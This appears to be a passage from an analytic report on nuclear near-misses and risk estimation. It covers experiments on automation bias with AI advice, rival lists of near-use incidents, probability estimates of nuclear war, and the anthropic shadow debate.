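Experiments can avoid selecting on the outcome because researchers decide when the machine is wrong and count every response. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

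Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI switched 20 percent of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25 percent, and those who knew most 16 percent. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less. Horowitz and Kahn read the higher rate in the middle group as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But the advice was often right, so these figures don't show how often people accepted errors.

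Kahn and colleagues come closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
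|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only for rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The model's 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. The cause is less certain, because the cadets had training in AI and military decisions but were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited) and answered three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar.

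Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as distrust of good advice, but it probably overstates that distrust. Their count of 1,592 rounds for the public is close to the total of about 1,580 we would get if 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45 percent of them. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, and people who were already right had nothing to change. Similarly, the figures for wrong advice are probably too low because some people had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI suggested it.

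Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing", and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was human or a machine. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets could not tell from the description whether the advice was right. Trusting a tested system is sensible only if the tests were good, and Petrov had reason to doubt that his system's tests were.

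These experiments leave out much of what matters in a bunker. The participants did not fear for their lives, and the design could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alarm. The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful warning system would be, so the measured rates of automation bias are probably too low for such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

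*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports experiments on whether a nuclear threat seems more credible if an automated system would carry it out. British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that came to its aid. The study found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automation makes such a threat more credible. It did not measure how often people correct a machine, but it suggests that a government might want to automate launches even if its officers were excellent judges of warnings.

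Automation bias reduces the benefit of a more accurate warning system but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces ten false alarms a year and officers accept 8 percent of them, or 0.8 a year. A better system produces one false alarm a year, but officers trust it more and accept half of its false alarms, or 0.5 a year. The better system would do more harm only if officers accepted more than 80 percent of its false alarms. Officers who had never seen it fail might do that, and they would have only one false alarm a year to learn from.

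## Two counts of the same record: thirteen near-uses or almost none

Two lists of near-misses cover many of the same episodes but support opposite conclusions. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis and colleagues describe 13 cases of near nuclear use. They conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviews 37 episodes and finds that none came close to nuclear war. He credits the prudence of the people in charge and safeguards that worked. His 37 episodes consist of 25 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, though an AI-generated abstract online gives 37 crises plus 12 incidents.

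### What goes on a list

Lewis and colleagues include cases in which people considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgment or misperception. They leave out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they think deliberate hedging drove the escalation. At least one case they kept doesn't fit the rule. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. Nobody had misread anything, so the case looks more like Berlin than like a false alarm.

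Tertrais started with other people's allegations and asked whether they were true. Such a list will naturally include exaggerations, just as a list of cases its compilers already consider close will look alarming.

| | Lewis and colleagues | Tertrais |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 13, from 1962 to 2002 | 37, since 1945 |
| Inclusion rule | Near use through misjudgment or misperception; no weapons accidents | Alleged nuclear crises and technical incidents |
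| Sources | Declassified documents, testimony, interviews and earlier histories | A 16-page review, so probably mostly published accounts |
| Overall verdict | Lucky, and the risk is higher than most people thought | None came close |
| November 1979 alarm | Only access to radar data let NORAD confirm that the alarm was false | Not close: the check worked |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | His prudence and scientific background were a significant factor | Not close: a careful officer, with others above him |
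| Able Archer 83 | High potential for misunderstanding, but disputed evidence of Soviet fear | Not close: neither side escalated |

In the last three rows, the reason given after "not close" is Tertrais's general explanation applied to that case. Both lists predate some of the best evidence on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum and Miles's work in the Eastern archives, which support different conclusions.

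Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small share of those that occurred and that official accounts should be read critically. Their own account is also inconsistent in places. They place Brzezinski's three telephone calls in the alarm of June 1980, then use them in their findings as a lesson of November 1979. They report that Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false, but later cite him as someone who chose not to relay information.

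Other researchers would have chosen other cases. Bennett names 12 contexts in which leaders contemplated nuclear use. He then says accidental or unauthorised use came close in 13 contexts, but lists 14. Those 14 include neither Petrov's alarm nor the American alarm of June 1980. He counts the Cuban missile crisis as one context although, by his account, it contained 12 incidents that could have led to unintended or unauthorised escalation. The total therefore depends heavily on what a researcher treats as one event.

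### The same episode, read twice

The American military has had 36 accidents with nuclear weapons that it classes as "Broken Arrows", according to Bennett. In several of them the weapons' conventional explosives went off, but there was never a nuclear explosion. An optimist can say that the safety devices worked 36 times and a pessimist that the country needed them 36 times, and since both are right, the total alone can't settle their disagreement.

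Suppose, with invented numbers, that four barriers stand between an error and a launch, and that each barrier stops nine in ten of the errors that reach it. Out of 10,000 errors, the barriers stop 9,000, then 900, then 90, then 9, and one gets through. Now suppose that each barrier stops only half. Out of 16 errors, they stop 8, 4, 2 and 1, and again one gets through. To tell the strong system from the weak one, we need to know how many errors each barrier stopped. A list of dramatic cases leaves out these numbers because it contains mostly errors that got past several barriers. The American conference counts, in which six of 999 possible threats went up a level, are a rare public record of such numbers.

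The arithmetic also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear accidents and false warnings. He compared two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that backup safeguards, training and learning from mistakes can make such organisations almost perfectly safe. Normal accidents theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that complex and tightly linked systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found the American record fitted Perrow's theory better. Safeguards can share a fault, and adding more of them can create new ways to fail.

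Tertrais could reply that decades of errors without a nuclear war are what high reliability theory predicts. Sagan would answer that both theories allow a long run without a disaster, so the evidence has to come from how the errors happened and whether organisations learned from them.

The two sides can disagree even when they accept the same facts. In October 1962 Britain had 59 of its 60 Thor nuclear missiles ready to fire within 15 minutes. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, wanted any further preparations to be unobtrusive because he thought mobilisation had sometimes caused wars. But airmen later recalled that the whole bomber force spent several hours on 27 October at five minutes' readiness, and nobody has explained why. Sagan treated the conduct of Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded the bombers, as an example of how a commander's interest in readiness can conflict with a government's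 interest in safety. Ian Madelin, a former head of the Ministry of Defence's air history branch, thought Cross had taken appropriate steps that he could carry out routinely and covertly.

### Prudence or luck

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole after a Soviet nuclear test, and the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they had to refuel. The Americans sent two fighters to escort him home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Only the president could authorise the use of these missiles, but a pilot could fire one by pushing a few buttons. Sagan wrote that the only remaining control was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

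The American and Soviet fighters never met, so nobody had to rely on that discipline. Maultsby ran out of fuel but glided clear of Soviet airspace. A day later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked Kennedy whether Moscow might not easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials are overconfident about managing nuclear crises, partly because they credit control for outcomes it did not produce. Maultsby's flight is a good example, since distance and fuel mostly kept the fighters apart.

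Critics can object that anyone can call a good outcome luck, and that the label explains nothing. Pelopidas's supporters can answer by saying what would count against them, namely an incident that a safeguard or a deliberate decision stopped. By that standard, the alarm of November 1979 was largely a success of control, because officers checked with the radar sites, while the U-2 flight was mostly luck. Neither list sorts its cases this way, and many would be hard to place because we don't know what would have happened next.

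Experiments on near-misses help explain why the two readings persist. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. Each person read that the mission had succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck. People rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In related tests, people who knew about earlier near-misses took greater risks. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depended on how the near-miss was described. People became less careful when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

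The two descriptions in the experiments are close to the two ways of describing a nuclear false alarm. Lewis and colleagues could say that Tertrais has mistaken an escape for a success, and they do warn that people forget near-misses as "non-events". Tertrais could answer that a frightening description can make people overestimate a danger, and that it is reasonable to trust a safeguard more after it has worked. The experiments show that the description influences people, but not which description is accurate for a particular alarm.

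### What both lists credit

Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais both credit human judgment, but they mean different things by it. Lewis and colleagues credit "prudent judgment", which involves recognizing what one doesn't know and may mean disobeying orders. They deny that trained judgment prevented nuclear use. Tertrais pairs prudence with safeguards, which suggests that careful people and good procedures work together. A rule requiring a person in the loop would satisfy both, but they might disagree about whether that person should follow the protocol.

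Neither list can show whether human judgment prevented nuclear use, because people were involved in every case and none after 1945 ended in nuclear use, which leaves nothing to compare. It is also easy to judge a decision prudent once we know that the episode ended well. Lewis and colleagues praise Petrov for dismissing a warning and the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky for passing one on. They think involving more people in a nuclear decision is usually safer, but grant that withholding information can be equally vital.

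One of their cases does contain a comparison. In October 1962 the Soviet authorities arrested Oleg Penkovsky, an intelligence officer spying for Britain and the United States. His handlers had told him to signal an imminent Soviet attack with two telephone calls, one minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and did not tell London. Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the calls and informed his superiors. They made further checks, and the Soviet Union caught and expelled an American diplomat.

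Lewis and colleagues credit Cowell's correct guess. But the CIA officer did the opposite, and no war followed because his superiors looked for more evidence before they acted. One man's intuition was not necessary in this case, although it might have been if those superiors had been quicker to believe the warning.

Only four of the 13 cases could also be about people checking machines, because only those four began with a report from a sensor or computer: the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. In the other nine, the danger came from people's decisions, mistakes and misunderstandings. During the 1999 Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan, for instance, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was apparently unaware that his own army had moved nuclear warheads. He later said he learned of it from President Clinton. If we use these cases to argue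 for human control, we should also count the times when people with control caused the trouble.

### From incidents to probabilities

Turning a list of incidents into a probability requires an estimate of how likely each incident was to end in nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) prepared for that step in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* but chose not to take it. Their model, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has 14 scenarios in two main branches. In one, a state deliberately strikes first. In the other, it strikes first in the false belief that it is retaliating. In the model, a state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and it uses them if that inclination crosses a threshold. Both the inclination and the threshold are uncertain, so the chance of war at any moment is the chance that the first exceeds the second.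 A false alarm may show that the inclination rose, but it seldom shows how far the inclination remained from the threshold.

Baum and colleagues also collected 60 incidents, perhaps the largest such dataset at the time. The dataset is broad and includes the Second World War, weapons accidents, the Hawaii alert of 2018 and the activities of terrorist groups. They did not rate how close each incident came to nuclear war because experts disagree about this, and they cite Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais as examples of opposite views.

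A calculation shows how much the estimated risk of nuclear war depends on those ratings. Without the Second World War, the dataset has 59 incidents over about 73 years, or 0.8 a year. Multiplying that rate by the average chance that an incident leads to nuclear war gives an annual probability of nuclear war. The chances in the first column are invented.

| Average chance that an incident leads to nuclear war | Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance that all 59 would end without one |
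|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 99% |

Taken at face value, our survival nearly rules out the top row. It does little to help us choose between the other two, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 100. If someone initially thought 1 percent and 0.01 percent equally likely, 59 harmless incidents would raise their probability for the lower figure to only about 64 percent. So Tertrais and Lewis can look at the same record and each keep roughly the view they started with.

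In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. At 1 percent, a child born today would have a better than even chance of seeing a major nuclear war in their lifetime.

Hellman's method comes from engineering, where analysts study the steps that lead to an accident and how often each step has occurred. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Concorde tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had punctured a tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died. This is a good argument for studying near-misses, but the analyst would have known how many flights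 and tyre failures there had been. Hellman acknowledges that a nuclear crisis is harder to measure, since it doesn't simply work or fail like a pump.

He gets to 1 percent by setting two bounds. He counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, starting in 1955. Going that long without a nuclear war would be very unlikely if the risk were 10 percent a year, so he takes 10 percent as the upper bound. His lower bound is 0.1 percent a year, which would let present policies continue for about 1,000 years. The 66 years contained one major crisis, over Cuba, so 1,000 years should contain about 15. He thinks at least one of those would likely become a nuclear war, so he concludes that 0.1 percent is too low. One percent is the power of ten between the two bounds.

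The lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Over 15 such crises, at least one war is more likely than not only if each crisis has at least a 4.5 percent chance of causing one. Hellman quotes participants who disagreed widely about the danger. The table shows what their estimates would imply if a crisis of that kind came every 66 years and nothing else could cause a nuclear war.

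| Estimate of the danger in 1962 | Chance of war in 15 such crises | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser) | 14% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Even (Kennedy's higher figure) | Over 99.9% | 0.8% |

If Bundy's estimate is right, Hellman's lower bound is too high. Kennedy's figures fit Hellman's range, but Kennedy was speaking of war, not necessarily nuclear war. Hellman can fairly answer that neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew about the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, so they may have set the odds too low.

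The rate of crises is uncertain too. With one event in 66 years, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from one crisis every 12 years to one every 2,600 years. Hellman also assumes that the risk is the same every year, because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. He thinks, though, that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955.

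His figures for single incidents are rougher still. He suggests about a 25 percent chance that the submarine B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, on the grounds that one of the two officers involved wanted to. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that he thought might lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman gives a 50 percent chance that the British general would have agreed, reasoning that one of the two thought the risk worth taking. This reasoning is wrong, because a vote among the people who happened to be present doesn't show how often such people disagree. Bennett rightly asks whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments.

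Bennett, more cautiously, thinks a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk, but he doubts it could produce a clear estimate. Even the lower bound requires judging how dangerous the known cases were. Also, as with the American alarm counts, a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk.

Professional forecasters are poorly placed to supply the missing judgments. They learn through calibration, which means checking whether the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that calibration on nuclear risk would require many cases of nuclear use and many near-misses, which the world doesn't have. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over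 London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02 percent to 0.000000005 percent. No such explosion occurred, which was consistent with all eight estimates.

Kwong and colleagues then held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Each group considered four imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through five further stages: 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

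For one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the last stage differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, one participant's figures implied an attack on an American state after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Specialists in nuclear policy were no more or less pessimistic than the forecasters.

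Part of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance gets a result of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1 percent chance gets one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Any estimate that follows a near-miss through a series of imagined steps has the same weakness.

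The participants also disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another 100 people had died. But in all three workshops, the average estimate was a 40 to 45 percent chance that an alert, if it came, would come before that point. Kwong and colleagues therefore suggest trying to prevent nuclear alerts early in a crisis, which might reduce the danger whichever participants were right about its size.

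## What our survival does to the evidence

In a 2022 forum thread, one participant argued that a longer list of nuclear near-misses should make people more confident that de-escalation works. Another replied that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette doesn't show that the risk was small. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) also takes the hopeful view. It describes several occasions when the superpowers could have fired but somebody held back, and doubts that this was "plain dumb luck".

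The roulette comparison works only if the player knows the odds. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of death in each round is one in six, however many rounds the player has survived. But someone who survives ten rounds without knowing how many bullets the gun holds should begin to suspect that it holds few or none. The nuclear near-misses are more like this second case, because nobody knew the odds.

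A player who loses at Russian roulette can't look back on the game, so every player who does look back has survived, however dangerous the game was. If a nuclear war would have left nobody to write its history, our record of avoiding one may be just as uninformative. This is the idea behind the anthropic shadow.

### The inference survivors would draw

The simplest derivation comes from Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, an astronomer's paper about disasters in the history of life. He considers one possible catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative hypothesis left only about 1,000 people alive. Let *P* be the probability that such a catastrophe occurred in some stretch of the past, and *Q* the probability that observers survive one. The past then has three possible outcomes:

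- no catastrophe, with probability 1 − *P*;
- a catastrophe that observers survive, with probability *PQ*;
- a catastrophe that leaves no observers, with probability *P*(1 − *Q*).

Only the first two leave anyone to look back. Among those who can, the probability of finding a catastrophe in the past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This equals *P* when everyone survives catastrophes and is smaller otherwise. It falls to zero as *Q* does. The table uses a true probability of 50 percent.

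| Chance that observers survive (*Q*) | Chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past | True probability divided by that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0 | No limit |

Ćirković calls the last column the overconfidence parameter, and the value 5.5 is his own example. He explains the effect as an asymmetry in time. We can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented our existence.

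In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this into a general warning about risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Analysts estimate these risks from how often such events have happened. The three argue that this method systematically underestimates the risk of events that tend to destroy observers. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

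An earlier paper, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), made the same point about physics disasters, such as the decay of empty space into a lower-energy state. Even if such events sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, they argued, we would still find ourselves on a planet that had been lucky so far. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our having survived. For example, the planets from Mercury to Neptune have not turned into black holes, and we would still be here to notice if one had. Using the ages of planets, they put the rate of natural catastrophes that would end life on Earth below one per billion years. They note that this limit does not cover disasters that technology makes possible, such as nuclear annihilation.

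### Thirteen alarms and no war

The same reasoning applies to nuclear alarms. Suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year for *T* years, and each has the same chance *p* of leading to a war that nobody survives. The expected number of alarms is λ*T*. The number that end harmlessly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, with mean λ*T*(1 − *p*). The chance that no alarm leads to war is e^(−λ*Tp*).

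Now suppose that survivors have counted 13 near-misses, the number on the Chatham House list. Very different pasts predict that count equally well.

| Expected number of alarms (λ*T*) | Chance of war per alarm (*p*) | Near-misses that survivors should expect | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| 14.4 | 10% | 13 | 24% |
| 26 | 50% | 13 | 0.0002% |
| 130 | 90% | 13 | Effectively zero |

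If we take our survival as given, we have to ignore the last column, and all four rows then fit the evidence equally well. The count depends only on the product λ(1 − *p*), so we cannot use it to determine whether alarms are common and deadly or rarer and harmless.

Independent evidence about λ would help. Engineers might estimate from tests that the sensors should have produced 26 alarms, when only 13 are on record. The gap could mean that governments kept the other 13 secret. It could also mean that half of all alarms end in war and that we were extraordinarily lucky, but that is much harder to believe.

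If we don't take survival as given, we can multiply the probability of the count by the probability of no war. The terms rearrange into

[e^(−λ*T*) (λ*T*)¹³ / 13!] × (1 − *p*)¹³

The rate now appears only in the brackets and the danger only in the last factor, so a change in one can no longer offset a change in the other. The last factor is 0.88 if each alarm has a 1 percent chance of leading to war, 0.25 if the chance is 10 percent, and 0.0001 if it is 50 percent. The evidence therefore favours 1 percent over 10 percent by about 3.5 to 1, and over 50 percent by about 7,000 to 1. The earlier upper bounds in this report on the danger of American false alarms used the same expression, so they rest on the assumption that survival counts as evidence.

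The forum thread also contained a test question. If the world reaches 2080 with twice as many near-misses behind it, should we think a single incident is more or less dangerous than we do now? With 26 incidents and no war, the odds favoring a 1 percent chance of war per incident over a 10 percent chance rise from 3.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so we should think it less dangerous. Someone who takes survival as given would learn nothing about the danger from any number of extra incidents.

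### The evidence that the shadow leaves out

The main critic, Thomas (2024), accepts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors will tend to have seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that survivors also know that they survived, which is evidence of a low rate. In his view the two effects cancel exactly, so the observed frequency is a good estimate if the record is long enough.

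Suppose, for example, that people with Ćirković's 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. The eruption rate could be low, at 1 in 11 per period, or high, at 1 in 2.

| | Eruption rate 1 in 11 | Eruption rate 1 in 2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
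| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 10% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

The argument for the shadow uses only the middle row, so it takes one eruption in 11 periods as evidence of a true rate of 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. The row correctly gives the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that the rate is 1 in 2, but that is a different question from what the rate is. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

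Thomas argues that survivors can count their survival as evidence, even though they could not have observed anything else. He imagines two people, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where life faces no danger. Jill studies Earth's geology and learns that life there has survived for many generations. She could have found a dead planet, so nobody would object to her taking its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

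*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, reaches a similar conclusion using an example in which a catastrophe never kills anyone but may turn the sky green for ever. People who still see a blue sky would be wrong to raise their estimate of the catastrophe rate to correct for a biased record. Blue skies do go with fewer catastrophes, but a blue sky is itself more likely if catastrophes are rare. One commenter defended the shadow by supposing that nobody can live under a green sky, so that the probabilities should assume a blue one from the start, but later withdrew support for that argument. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, claims more broadly that uncertainty about selection can affect any set of things, and that observers need no special method.

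The essay also has an argument about decisions. Suppose there are two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive, and then you must play again with either gun. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, and a player who switches has about one chance in 1,000, because switching means using the dangerous gun once. An onlooker would bet on the player who keeps the gun. I find this the most persuasive of the arguments because it doesn't depend on any view about what it means to be an observer.

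Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies the criticism to the Cold War. In her example, the Cold War carries either a 99 percent or a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the two are equally likely at first. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. She compares the two standard theories of how to reason about one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random observer from whichever world is real. The self-indication assumption adds that worlds with more observers were more likely to contain you. The theories start from different odds because the second gives more weight to worlds where people survive. Once you learn that you live after the Cold War, both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, which leaves the 99 percent figure with a probability of about 1.1 percent. They agree because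 every world consistent with what you have learned has the same population.

Thomas finds the same mistake in attempts to correct for the shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom treated the existence of observers as background and counted only the Earth's late formation as evidence. They concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the typical time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years. With all the evidence included, the same model gives at least 4.5 billion, so their correction made catastrophes look more frequent than their data implied.

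Thomas's argument rests on a choice that others dispute. Suppose someone has forgotten who and when they are, but knows that a fair coin will decide how many people ever live. They could give heads a 50 percent chance before or after they remember who they are, but often they can't consistently do both. Thomas picks the later moment, since people normally reason about chances while knowing who they are. Those who pick the earlier one can end up with the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. The doomsday argument is still a different claim from the anthropic shadow.

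### If there are many Earths

*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the effect would hold if there were a great many inhabited worlds and we compared ourselves only with observers at the same point in their world's history. With enough worlds, some will reach that point however dangerous worlds are, so we learn little about the danger from finding ourselves on one that did.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed, 2022) applies both assumptions to nuclear weapons. Reed asks which version of Earth a person living in the 2020s should expect to be on. The first example is an accident in Arkansas in September 1980, when a wrench dropped 80 feet and hit a Titan II missile. The missile exploded hours later and threw its nine-megaton warhead clear of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. Reed adds the 1961 crash of a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons in North Carolina,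 the submarine B-59 and the Norwegian rocket. If each had an even chance of causing a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of escaping all four was about 6 percent. Allowing for other dangers, Reed assumes for the sake of argument a 95 percent chance of catastrophe before 2020.

It then weights each world by its population. The resulting formula has the same form as Ćirković's, but *Q* is now the population of a world after a nuclear war divided by that of a world without one. Reed sets *Q* at 5 percent. If half of all Earths had suffered a nuclear war, about 95 percent of the people alive in the 2020s would still live on the undamaged ones. Most people would live on undamaged Earths unless more than 95 percent of Earths had suffered a nuclear war.

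The coin flips are the weakest part of the paper. Nobody has shown that an accidental explosion in Arkansas or North Carolina would have started a war, and the paper uses the popular versions of the B-59 and Yeltsin stories, which the evidence only partly supports. Reed admits that the real probabilities are unknowable and that some may be lower.

The choice of comparison group is just as doubtful. If we compare ourselves with everyone who ever lives, rather than only with people in the 2020s, the anthropic shadow no longer follows in that form, and we get something like the doomsday argument instead. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the shadow, has written that conclusions of this kind deserve scientific respect only if they survive reasonable changes in the comparison group, which this one does not.

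### Wars that leave people to look back

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for a disaster that sterilises the planet, because a nuclear war would probably leave many observers. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (Kaufman, 2013) makes this point about mutually assured destruction, the theory that fear of retaliation kept the peace. If a demon killed everyone whenever a coin came up tails, only people who had seen heads would be left. A nuclear war would kill billions, but others would survive and perhaps rebuild. Observers today therefore over-represent the peaceful outcome only by the ratio of the population without a war to the population after one. The closer that ratio is to one, the more we can learn from our peaceful past.

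Nobody knows the ratio. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) cites a climate simulation in which a full-scale war between the United States and Russia cools much of the main farming regions by about 20°C for two summers. Tegmark sees no basis for assuming that most people would survive. In the forum thread, the participant who compared near-misses to Russian roulette assumed that 99 percent of Americans and Europeans would die, but someone else could not find that figure in the study cited for it.

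The table shows how strongly the absence of a nuclear war would favour a 50 percent historical risk over a 95 percent one if everything Reed claims about the shadow were true, including that there are many Earths.

| Population after a war, as a share of the population without one | Share of people with no war behind them, if the risk was 50% | The same, if the risk was 95% | Odds for the lower risk |
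|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 67% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| 5% | 95% | 51% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 1% | 99% | 84% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Even |

On the critics' view, the odds are 10 to 1 in every row. On Reed's view, our peaceful past is still weak evidence for the lower risk even with 95 percent fewer people, and it becomes worthless only if nobody survives.

Taylor reports a related argument from Michael Vassar. If nuclear wars were very likely and people rebuilt after them, most people in the long run would live after the first one. We should then expect to find mass deaths from a nuclear war in our own past, and we don't.

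Our survival hardly affects the evidence about smaller uses of nuclear weapons. If B-59 had fired its torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, almost everyone now alive would probably still have been born, and the explosion would be in every history of the crisis. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence about limited use, even for someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow argument. It is weaker evidence about whether a limited use would have grown into a general war, because no limited use has occurred in that time.

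### Missing cases that really happened

Ordinary survivorship bias does not depend on any of this. In the story about Abraham Wald and the bombers, the missing planes had existed, and the air force knew how many had taken off. The nuclear record is also missing some real alarms, which are documented in closed archives and could still be added. The anthropic shadow, by contrast, concerns wars that never happened, so no archive could contain them.

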